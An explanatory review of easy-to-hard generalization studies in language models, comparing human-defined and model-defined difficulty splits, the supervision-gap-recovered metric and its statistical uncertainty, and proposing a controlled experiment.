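Human difficulty labels are poor predictors of which questions a model will get wrong. They do describe which questions people can answer, though, and therefore which ones people could label. An easy-to-hard experiment tests whether labels for the easy questions are enough to make a model good at the hard ones. Hase and colleagues designed theirs as follows:

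1. Choose a difficulty measure and divide the dataset into easy, medium and hard questions.
2. Train one copy of a model on easy questions and another on the same number of hard questions.
3. Test both copies on hard questions that neither has trained on.
4. Test the untrained model on the same questions.

The hard-trained copy sets a ceiling by showing what the model can achieve with reliable labels for hard questions, which a team with a real supervision problem doesn't have. The experiment also needs the untrained model because a large pretrained model can already answer many hard questions, and those correct answers shouldn't be credited to the easy labels.

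In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues instead used a weaker model with full supervision as the baseline. Hase and colleagues found that their strong model often beat such a baseline without any training, so measuring improvement from it would have made the easy labels look more useful than they were.

### Supervision gap recovered

The result of the experiment is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

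SGR = (E − U) / (H − U)

E is the accuracy on hard test questions after easy training, H is the accuracy after hard training, and U is the accuracy with no training. If the untrained model scores 60%, the easy-trained one 67% and the hard-trained one 70%, the SGR is 7/10, or 70%. In a talk about the study, Hase and colleagues gave an example from ARC, a set of school science questions, where the untrained model scored 83.1%, the easy-trained one 89.7% and the hard-trained one 89.9%. Easy training recovered 6.6 of the 6.8 points gained by hard training, or 97%.

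SGR divides by the gain from hard training, so it becomes unstable when that gain is small. Suppose the untrained model scores 60% and the easy-trained and hard-trained models both score 61%. The SGR is 100%, but one point more or less for the easy-trained model would make it 200% or zero. If hard training lowers the score to 59% and easy training raises it to 62%, the SGR is −200%, although easy training did better.

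If the three accuracies have independent errors with standard errors s(E), s(H) and s(U), the standard error of the SGR is approximately

√( s(E)² + SGR² × s(H)² + (1 − SGR)² × s(U)² ) / (H − U)

If each of the three scores has a standard error of one point, the SGR of 0.70 in the first example has a 95% margin of error of about 0.25. If hard training had gained only two points instead of ten, the margin for the same SGR would be about 1.2, making the estimate useless. Testing every model on the same questions reduces the error somewhat, because an unusually hard sample of questions lowers all three scores together.

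A paper should therefore report the SGR, the three accuracies, and the difference in accuracy between hard and easy training, which stays meaningful when the gain is small.

### Datasets and training methods

The table shows where Hase and colleagues separated easy questions from hard ones. The MMLU questions come only from maths, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, and StrategyQA has general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts.

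| Dataset | Questions | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,521 | School grade | 3–5 | 6–7 | 8 |
| ARC | 3,521 | Expert rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ARC | 3,521 | Bloom level | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| MMLU | 1,746 | Level of study | High school | – | College |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| GSM8k | 2,065 | Reasoning steps | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–11 |

For question length, answer length and the MDL score, they called the easiest 30% of questions easy and the hardest 30% hard.

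They used three ways of fitting a model to the examples:

- **In-context learning** puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone. The prompts had ten examples for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two datasets.
- **Linear probing** trains a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of 160 questions and their answer options.
- **QLoRA** fine-tunes the model on 160 questions, usually in only about 12 parameter updates.

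The examples for GSM8k, and for most of the StrategyQA experiments, also included written reasoning steps.

The training set is limited to 160 questions because hard questions are scarce. MMLU has 603 college questions in these subjects, so training on 160 leaves 443 for the test. Each experiment ran five times with different training examples. A typical in-context experiment on 2,000 questions with a 70-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on four GPUs, so a university group could repeat it.

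### Results for Llama-2-70B

These are the main results, for Llama-2-70B with in-context learning. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true SGR were zero.

| Dataset and measure | SGR | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 0.96 | ± 0.10 | < 0.0001 |
| ARC, expert rating | 0.98 | ± 0.36 | 0.0033 |
| ARC, Bloom level | 1.00 | ± 0.20 | < 0.0001 |
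| MMLU, level of study | 0.97 | ± 0.59 | 0.0788 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 0.72 | ± 0.93 | 0.0788 |
| GSM8k, reasoning steps | 0.79 | ± 0.60 | 0.0125 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap and describe the results as statistically significant. By their p-values, the ARC and GSM8k estimates differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, but the MMLU and StrategyQA estimates do not.

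The MMLU row is odd because a margin of 0.59 gives an interval of 0.38 to 1.56, which is well above zero. Its p-value is also identical to StrategyQA's. One of them may be a copying mistake, or the estimates may be too skewed for a symmetric margin to describe.

To get the margins, the researchers arranged the right and wrong answers in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each of the five runs. They then resampled the rows and columns with replacement 100,000 times, recalculating the SGR each time. This method is sensible because it accounts for chance variation in both the test questions and the training examples. With only five runs, however, it probably understates the variation from the training examples.

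Recovering more than 0% of the gap is also a low bar. Only two of the six intervals support the claim that easy training recovers at least 70% of it: ARC by grade (0.86 to 1.06) and ARC by Bloom level (0.80 to 1.20). The StrategyQA interval runs from −0.21 to 1.65, so easy training might have done nothing there or worked much better than hard training.

The raw accuracies are easier to interpret. On hard ARC questions, switching between easy, medium and hard examples in the prompt changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points under any of the three difficulty measures. Accuracy ranged from 66.2% to 68.3% on hard StrategyQA questions and from 23.7% to 28.2% on hard GSM8k questions. The difficulty of the examples mattered little in most of these comparisons, with GSM8k the most likely exception. Training on easy examples with QLoRA also did worse on GSM8k, while the SGR stayed between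 70% and 100% on the other three datasets.

Testing on all the questions instead of only the hard ones gave SGRs of 0.87 to 1.00, all clearly above zero. These estimates have smaller margins of error because there are more test questions. But many of those questions are easy, so the results support only the weaker claim that easy examples are good training data in general.

### Splitting by MDL instead

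A human label such as "college level" reflects what is hard for the real supervisor, who might be a teacher able to mark high-school answers but not college ones. With the MDL score, the four smaller models used to compute it stand in for the supervisor, and Llama-2-70B has to answer the questions that are hard for them. Hase and colleagues used human labels as well as the MDL score because what is hard for people may not match what is hard for models.

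Hase and colleagues report that SGR also stayed high on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA under their additional measures, which include MDL. They plotted these results as accuracies, and their table of SGR estimates and margins covers only the human labels, so there are no published per-dataset MDL estimates to compare with the human-label estimates of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.72. They did not run MDL on GSM8k because the smaller models were too poor at it and generating long answers for further splits would have taken too much compute.

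"Much the same" is imprecise here. The hardest 30% of questions by MDL is about 1,060 in ARC, 690 in StrategyQA and 520 in MMLU. The margin on MMLU was 0.59 with 603 hard questions, so a fairly large difference between the two kinds of measure could have gone unnoticed, unless training on hard questions gained much more under the MDL split.

Mislabelled questions also usually end up in the group that is hard by MDL, so the hard-trained model learns from more errors than the easy-trained one. This could lower the ceiling and raise the SGR even if generalization is no better. A school grade doesn't depend on the gold label, so it avoids this problem.

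### From third grade to college

High school to college is a modest step, so Hase and colleagues also tested a wider gap. They used in-context learning to give Llama-2-70B school science questions from ARC, then tested it on the college questions from MMLU. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples, compared with 97% with high-school examples from MMLU.

The drop from 97% to 74% can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because the easier examples also come from another dataset, with no computer science and little maths. The drop from 74% to 57% is a better comparison because both sets of examples come from ARC, but it is small in absolute terms. Training examples raised accuracy on the whole MMLU set by 8.5 points. If the gain on college questions was similar, 17% of that gain is about 1.5 points, or nine questions out of 603. A decline with easier examples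 is plausible, and Hase and colleagues saw some decline with the other training methods too, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Hase (2024) states the result more strongly in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, claiming that exam scores on college questions are almost as good after training on third-grade questions as after training on college ones. This fits the raw scores, because even a model that recovers only 57% of a gap of eight or nine points ends up about four points short. Whether that difference counts as "almost as good" depends on what the model is for.

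### When easy labels are the better buy

The comparisons so far give both models the same number of correctly labelled examples. In practice, hard examples cost more to label and are mislabelled more often, so Hase and colleagues also ran two linear-probe experiments that account for both problems.

In the cost experiment, a hard label was assumed to cost twice as much as an easy one, so 40 easy examples cost the same as 20 hard ones. Training sets ranged from 10 to 320 examples. At equal cost, training on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than training on hard examples did.

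In the noise experiment, a share of the easy examples and twice that share of the hard ones were given wrong labels. On MMLU, easy data was the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

There is little evidence for the assumption that hard questions cost more to label. Hase and colleagues point out that their MMLU subjects include about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but this may only reflect which exams were available to the people who compiled the dataset. Cost also matters less if ten examples are enough, because most projects can afford to label ten hard questions if anyone can label them at all. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B answered 91.8% of all ARC questions correctly, compared with 89.5% after QLoRA training on 160 examples.

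The assumption about noise is better supported. Experts get an estimated 89.8% of MMLU questions right and at most 72% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA, which implies error rates of about 10% and at least 28%. But high-school labels are probably wrong much less than 10% of the time, and below that level the advantage of easy data was not clear. The experiment may understate the harm from noisy hard labels, though, since Chong and colleagues found that people's mistakes damage a model more than random ones do.

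A team that can choose between easy and hard questions should first estimate its labeling error rate on each, for instance by having several experts independently label the same 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

### Why ten easy examples might be enough

Ten questions about primary-school science can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, perhaps by leading it to answer according to an internal representation of what is true, which would work at any difficulty. They say they aim to elicit knowledge the model may have, not to teach it anything new.

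A simpler possibility is that the examples only show the model how to format its answers. To check this, the researchers wrote prompts with trivial questions in the right format, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow. Format turned out not to be the whole explanation, because models still scored differently depending on the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best real examples did significantly better than the trivial ones.

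In the same check, when the StrategyQA prompts had no written reasoning, hard examples did not improve Llama-2-70B's score on hard questions. The denominator of the SGR is then close to zero, so the SGR has no useful meaning.

Canavan and colleagues further tested the idea of a general truth representation. They trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material. The probe ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B and 67% of the time with the 8B version. But when they used it to assess whether politicians' statements were factually correct, its outputs followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. A probe trained on easy cases can evidently pick up some other feature that is prominent in the hard ones.

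If the hard cases had no gold labels, nobody could detect this failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues more generally that training on an easier task removes the need to check answers on the hard one only if the generalization is predictable. Applying an SGR to unsolved research problems assumes that the same pattern continues beyond the questions people can label, and the drop between eighth-grade and third-grade examples is a reason for some caution.

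Contamination can also distort the comparison, and Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the test questions were in their models' pretraining data. Qwen-72B scored about 85% on hard StrategyQA questions, roughly 18 points above the best result from Llama-2-70B or Mixtral, and the researchers concluded that it had apparently been trained on the dataset. If a model has memorised the answers, almost any examples may bring them out, and easy and hard examples will look equally good. Using hard test questions that are private or newer than the model avoids this problem.

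### Newer and smaller models

Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, solved 56% of GSM8k with eight examples, while the models of 4 to 14 billion parameters that Pikus and colleagues trained in 2025 scored between 68% and 92%. More recent experiments also tend to use reinforcement learning on thousands of problems instead of a handful of examples.

The closest of them is *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, in which Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained one version of each model on levels 1 to 3 and another on all five. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 21.5% after training on the easier problems and 18.7% after training on all of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% and 36.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47% in both cases.

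Training on the easier problems gave better results even on the hard test questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0% of level 4 problems and 14.9% of level 5 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% after training on all five levels. A random sample of all five levels, equal in size to the easier set, did worse than the full dataset, so the smaller training set can't explain the advantage.

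The experiment has no model trained only on hard problems, so SGR can't be calculated from it. It instead tests whether adding hard labels helps a team that already has easy ones, and for these small models it did not. Yadav and colleagues think this is because the models almost never solve the hardest problems during training and so get hardly any useful reward from them. They expect the result to reverse for models above 70 billion parameters, but they did not test any that large.

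A second comparison used GSM8k's school problems for training and the MATH problems with numerical answers for testing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8k, compared with 39.4% after training on MATH levels 1 to 3 and 39.0% after training on all MATH levels. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but the smallest model did worse after training on GSM8k than on MATH. All GSM8k answers are numbers, so part of the gain may come from practice with the answer format.

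Other studies favour hard data:

- In *Chart-RL* (2026), a model that trained on easy questions about charts soon got about 90% of them right and then stopped improving. Its scores on both test benchmarks fell by about 1%, while training on hard questions raised them.
- *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares training on hard problems alone with training on a full dataset. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned far more slowly from the hard problems, but given 128 attempts at each question, it then solved more of those that the original model could not.

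The two groups of results may be less contradictory than they look, because GRPO needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these questions differ between models. Kordi and colleagues suspect that human difficulty labels also contribute to the disagreement between studies.

The training method also makes a difference. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 simpler versions of a set of tasks improved on more complex versions with every method except ordinary fine-tuning. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models on coding rules whose violations are easy to detect and tested them on rules whose violations are hard to detect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the easy rules lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the hard rules and slightly raised Llama-3.2-3B's. The explanation offered is that fine-tuning encourages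 a model to memorise its training examples. That would also fit the success of Hase and colleagues, whose light training left little room for memorisation.

Training only on hard problems can also fail. In the maths experiments of *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reinforcement learning on hard problems alone did much worse than training the same way on easy problems alone or on both.

A proper repeat of the 2024 experiment would use human difficulty labels and three versions of a current large model, one trained on easy examples, one trained on hard examples and one untrained. It would also need a test on which the model still has room to improve. If the true SGR is close to 1 and accuracy is about 80%, a margin of error of 0.25 requires about 500 hard questions when hard training gains 20 points, but nearly 8,000 when it gains only five. These figures come from the standard error formula and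 ignore differences between runs. Finding a task where training still makes a large difference is therefore usually a better way to get a precise answer than adding questions to an old benchmark.

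## Repeating the experiment with model-defined difficulty

When people define which questions are hard, training on easy ones often works almost as well as training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which only models define difficulty, and found that training mostly helped on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated how well models generalize between difficulty levels, and name human difficulty labels as one likely reason. But their experiment differs from the earlier ones in other ways that could also explain their result.

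They used their IRT scores from thousands of leaderboard models to divide each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest). They then fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for every bin and for seven instruction-tuned models: four from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three from the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion). This produced 420 fine-tuned models.

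The difficulty ranking of the questions hardly depends on which models' answers are used. When the researchers re-estimated it from random subsets, some with only a quarter of the models, every new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the original. However, the bins are small because the leaderboard that supplied the answers mostly covers only the benchmarks' test questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Questions per bin | Standard error of a change in accuracy |
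|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12,032 | 1,203 | 1.3 points |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,250 | 525 | 2.0 points |
| MATH (competition maths, level 5 only) | 1,324 | 132 | 3.9 points |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 1,319 | 132 | 3.9 points |
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 117 | 4.1 points |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 76 | 5.1 points |

The last column assumes that fine-tuning changes whether one answer in five is correct. Kordi and colleagues used a single random seed, so variation between training runs adds to these errors. They left two other datasets out of their main results because bins of fewer than 55 questions gave no meaningful sign that the models had learned the task. MuSR's bins are not much larger, with 76 questions each.

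### Gains close to the training bin

For each pair of bins, the researchers report how much fine-tuning changed the model's accuracy compared with the untrained model. Gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance. The fine-tuned model could do worse than the untrained one on bins that were much easier or much harder than the training bin.

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B did well on neighbouring easy bins after training on bin 0, but its results worsened quickly from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions. Results on ARC hardly changed anywhere. GSM8k was the main exception for the Qwen2.5 models, as their gains there transferred moderately well to other bins. The Llama models showed no such transfer on most GSM8k bins.

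The decline with distance is the most convincing part of the study. Within a dataset, every fine-tuned copy starts from the same model and trains on the same number of questions with the same settings. If nearby bins help more than distant ones, the questions themselves must be the reason.

Topic could explain some of the poor transfer between bins, though. BBH combines many tasks, and one of its bin 0 questions asks for the value of a short expression made of "true", "false", "and" and "not". If models find some tasks much easier than others, bins 0 and 9 will contain mostly different tasks, and poor transfer between them may have little to do with difficulty. The subjects in MMLU-Pro could cause the same problem. Ranking questions separately within each task or subject would remove it. GSM8k has only one kind of question, which may be why the Qwen gains spread further there, but this doesn't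 explain the Llama results.

### Did human labels inflate the earlier results?

The table compares the main experiments of Hase and colleagues with those of Kordi and colleagues.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty measure | Human labels, plus MDL | IRT from leaderboard answers |
| Main model | Llama-2-70B without instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 14B with instruction tuning |
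| Training | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt, or light training on 160 | Five epochs of full fine-tuning on 76 to 1,203 examples |
| Random seeds | 5 | 1 |
| Groups compared | Broad groups, such as the easiest and hardest 30% | Single tenths |
| Main result | SGR on hard questions | Change from the untrained model |

The difference in the last row is probably the most important. Kordi and colleagues have no result for training and testing within one bin, because the training and test questions would have been the same. Without it, nobody can calculate the SGR, which needs the accuracy of a model trained on hard questions. A two-point gain on bin 9 from training on bin 0 would be poor if training on other bin 9 questions would have gained 20 points, but excellent if it would have gained only two.

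The researchers could fill this gap by dividing every bin in half, training on one half and testing on the other. MMLU-Pro would still have about 600 questions in each half, but MuSR would have only 38, so it would need more questions first.

Instruction tuning also leaves less room for improvement. The base model that Hase and colleagues used scored 4.8% on GSM8k with no examples and 56.2% with eight. An instruction-tuned model already works through problems and states answers, so it has much of this benefit before the experiment starts. A small gain over such a model doesn't show that easy examples are worse than hard ones.

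Full fine-tuning can also harm a model's performance. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the answers or solutions supplied with MATH, every model became significantly worse than it had been without training. They therefore replaced the solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Problems that neither model solved presumably kept their original solutions, and most of these would be in the hardest bins. The hard bins in MATH may therefore differ from the easy ones in solution style as well as difficulty.

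In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without using model-defined difficulty. They generated school maths problems with a known number of arithmetic operations, a feature a human rubric would count. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 or 10,000 problems of a single difficulty. Training on fairly easy problems improved its results on easy problems but worsened them on harder ones. Training on too few very difficult problems lowered accuracy at every difficulty level.

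The best training difficulty rose with the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which harder problems resemble the hard test problems more closely but take more examples to learn. If they are right, a few hundred very hard questions make an especially bad training set, which could explain why training on the hardest BBH bins, with 525 questions each, made the model worse at easy questions.

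#### How far apart are easy and hard?

Some of the disagreement may come from the distance between the groups. If difficulty scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the easiest and hardest 30% are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, while those of the easiest and hardest tenths are 3.5 apart. The distance shrinks further when the researcher sorts by one measure and the model responds to another:

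gap on the model's scale = r × gap on the human scale

Most of the correlations Kordi and colleagues report between human and model difficulty are below 0.3. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the easiest and hardest 30% of examples by human label differ by only 0.7 standard deviations in model difficulty. The widest comparison between IRT bins covers a gap five times as large. A model that generalizes well across the smaller gap but badly across the larger one would produce both sets of results.

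This supports part of the argument about human labels. As Kordi and colleagues point out, these labels mix questions that are easy for models with questions that are hard for them. But a result from a human split is an overestimate only when someone extends it to questions that models usually fail. If college questions are only slightly harder for a model than high-school ones, a team that can label only high-school questions needs to know that, and a human split is the right way to find out.

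Choosing questions that models fail may also remove the ones that easy examples help with. Hase and colleagues think a few examples mainly draw out what a model already knows. Suppose a set of 100 college questions contains 50 that the untrained model gets right, 20 that it could get right after a few examples, and 30 that are beyond it. Easy examples raise its score from 50 to 70. In a set of 100 questions chosen because models fail them, the numbers might be 5, 5 and 90, and the same examples would raise the score from 5 to 10. If hard examples do no better, the SGR is 100% in both sets, even though the gain is 20 points in the first and 5 in the second.

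Hase and colleagues ran the closest existing test of the definition of difficulty itself. They split the data by MDL, kept the questions, models and training the same, and report that the SGR stayed high. This is some evidence against blaming human labels alone.

### Wrong answers and trick questions in the hardest bin

A model that answers a mislabelled question correctly gets no credit for it, so sorting by model failure moves such questions towards the hard end. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used a pool that included 5,984 MMLU questions re-annotated by humans, who flagged 374 of them (6.25%) as having errors. The flagged questions had an average IRT difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. If a quarter of the flagged questions were in the hardest tenth, they would make up about 16% of that tenth.

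The choice of IRT model affects where these questions fall on the difficulty scale. Kordi and colleagues also tried a four-parameter version, which gives each question its own upper limit on the chance of success. It placed questions that no model could answer in bins 4 and 5, near the middle of the scale, because a low limit explained the failures. The researchers considered this misleading and chose the one-parameter version, which puts such questions at the hard end whether they are difficult or broken.

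The upper limit is still useful for finding broken questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes earlier work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used the limit to filter out questions nobody could solve. A researcher could fit both versions, have people review the questions with a low limit, and then form the bins from the one-parameter scores.

Badly written questions also tend to look harder. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares multiple-choice questions that have at least two writing flaws with those that have fewer. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, the average difficulty was 0.24 for the more flawed questions and −0.25 for the rest. The more flawed questions also had a higher average difficulty on ARC and on CQA, a set of common-sense questions.

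On one MMLU-Pro question in the hardest bin, a model can use the right method and still choose the wrong answer. The question asks for the smallest sample that gives an election poll a margin of error of 2.5 points at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. The question is valid, but it partly tests whether the solver remembers to round up.

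Failure can also depend on how researchers run the model. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) looks at GSM8k and MATH problems that four open-weight models failed in all six sampled attempts. Depending on the model and dataset, the models solved 10.3% to 22.9% of these problems in at least one of six other attempts. In these attempts, the model always chose the most likely next token, and five of the six also included small changes to its internal activations. A researcher who labels problems "hard" because the model failed a few sampled attempts will therefore include some that the model can solve.

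Wrong gold labels lower the score a model can reach. If 16% of the questions in a bin have the wrong recorded answer, a model that always answers correctly scores 84%, and a real gain of 10 points appears as at most 8.4. Errors in the test set affect the SGR less than errors in the hard training set do, because test errors shrink the gains from easy and hard training by roughly the same factor.

Label errors are probably a minor factor in Kordi and colleagues' results. When they checked the hardest bins, they found only five wrong labels in GSM8k's, for example, which is under 4% of that bin. Anyone using the same method on a less carefully checked dataset should do the same review.

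### Chess ratings, model size and matched rankings

Burns and colleagues tried three definitions of difficulty in the same paper, and the results don't divide neatly into human and model measures.

Burns and colleagues' most precise measure of difficulty for humans comes from chess puzzles on Lichess. The site treats each attempt as a game between a player and a puzzle and rates both, so puzzles that strong players fail get high ratings. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300, usually 50,000 puzzles, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. Training left performance on these hard puzzles about the same or slightly worse. It did improve performance on puzzles somewhat beyond the training range, often up to a rating of 1,500 or higher.

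This pattern is much like the one in the IRT bins, but here people's results defined the difficulty, so human labels don't always produce good transfer. The chess ratings form a fine scale based on many attempts, whereas school grade and the number of reasoning steps are coarse, so a measure's precision may matter as much as who supplied it.

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that gets it right, provided that all larger models do too. For example, if four models are ordered from smallest to largest and only the second gets an item wrong, the item's difficulty is the size of the third. They then trained on items up to various difficulty limits, always with the same number of examples and with correct labels.

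Raising the limit generally improved accuracy. For smaller models, accuracy rose and then fell once the training items were too hard for the model. Large models often did well after training only on easy items. The test set contained items of every difficulty, so these results show that easy items can be good training data, but not how much they help on the hardest questions.

The third definition used GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 chose the easier question in each pair, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions by these ratings worked very well. Burns and colleagues warn that this could be because noise in the ratings left some hard questions in the easy group. They also noticed that GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context may make some of them easier for small models.

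*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) collects six datasets with a numerical difficulty for every item. The scores come from people's results for maths competitions, programming contests and chess puzzles, and from leaderboard models for GSM8k, ARC and WinoGrande. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes the labels in all six as "human-grounded", though it also lists the two sources.

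Kordi and colleagues explain that, for the leaderboard datasets, Ding and colleagues searched for the group of models whose difficulty ranking best matched the judgements of human annotators. This makes the scores more relevant to human supervision, but the scores' agreement with people partly results from the search. A fair check would compare the chosen models with people on questions that were not used to choose the models.

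Ding and colleagues also found that models generalize best when training and test questions are equally difficult. Their study and the chess study both found limited transfer with difficulty scores tied to human results or judgements. Both used finer scales than most of the human labels in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

### An experiment that changes only the split

To test whether the definition of difficulty matters by itself, a researcher needs a dataset with both human-defined and model-defined scores and must keep everything else the same. The competition problems in Easy2Hard-Bench are a possible starting point because the organisers publish the share of students who solved each one. Running several dozen models on the same problems would supply the model-defined scores.

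1. **Check the labels first.** Review the questions that most models fail, and correct or remove the broken ones before making any split.
2. **Score with separate models.** Use models that won't take part in the training experiment. Otherwise, the hard set will contain the tested model's own mistakes by design.
3. **Split both ways.** Set aside half of the questions for testing. Within each topic, take the easiest and hardest 30% by human error rate, then do the same by model difficulty.
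4. **Train on equal numbers of questions.** Train copies of one model on the human-easy, human-hard, model-easy and model-hard groups and on a random sample. Keep an untrained copy.
5. **Test every copy on both hard sets.** Use at least five seeds, with new training samples each time, and calculate the SGR for each set.
6. **Add a noisy model split.** Add random noise to the model scores until they are as unreliable as the human ones, sort the questions again and repeat the training.

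The last step tests the warning from Burns and colleagues. Suppose the SGR is 0.9 with the human split and 0.5 with the model split. If the noisy model split also gives about 0.9, imprecise labels explain the difference. If it stays near 0.5, people and models find different examples hard, and this affects transfer. If the human split and the original model split give about the same SGR, the definition of difficulty was not the cause, and the training method or the choice of baseline is the more likely explanation.

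If the two measures have a correlation of 0.3, the two hard sets would share about 43% of their questions, compared with 30% by chance. If the test half has 1,500 questions, about 190 would be hard by both measures and about 260 by each measure alone. Results for these three groups should appear separately, because the questions that only people find hard are the best test of whether easy labels draw out knowledge the model already has. With 260 questions, a change in accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points under the same assumption as before, so detecting small differences would require a larger dataset.

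A second version of the experiment could use the easiest and hardest 10% of questions instead of 30%. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in difficulty between the groups. The second version would need many more questions, since each test group would be a third of the size.

### Which definition to use

The right measure depends on what the experiment is supposed to find out.

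| Question | Suitable difficulty measure |
|---|---|
| Can people's labels on easy questions train a model for questions people can't label? | Error rates of the people who would do the labelling |
| Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? | The weaker model's results on questions it hasn't trained on |
| Which examples should a particular model train on? | That model's own success rate or training dynamics |
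| Does a model that solves hard questions also solve easy ones? | IRT difficulty from many models |

For the first question, a rubric such as school grade is an acceptable substitute when error rates are unavailable, but the labels should come from a group close to the real supervisors. For the third, scores from thousands of other models are less useful than they seem. Liu and colleagues found that stronger models benefited from a wider range of training difficulties than weaker ones, so the best examples for one model may be too hard for another.

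The fourth question matters for benchmarks that contain only very hard problems. Kordi and colleagues found that training on harder questions often improved results on other hard questions while leaving results on easier ones unchanged or worse. A model that scores high on competition maths may therefore have lost accuracy on school maths, so developers should test both.

Studies of easy-to-hard generalization should report results for both human-defined and model-defined splits whenever the data allow it. They should also report the correlation between the two difficulty measures, the share of questions that appear in both hard sets, and the estimated rate of label errors in each set. If SGR were 0.9 on questions that are hard for people and 0.3 on questions that are hard for models, the result would be encouraging for a team short of expert labels, but the team should expect little improvement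 on the questions its model currently fails.
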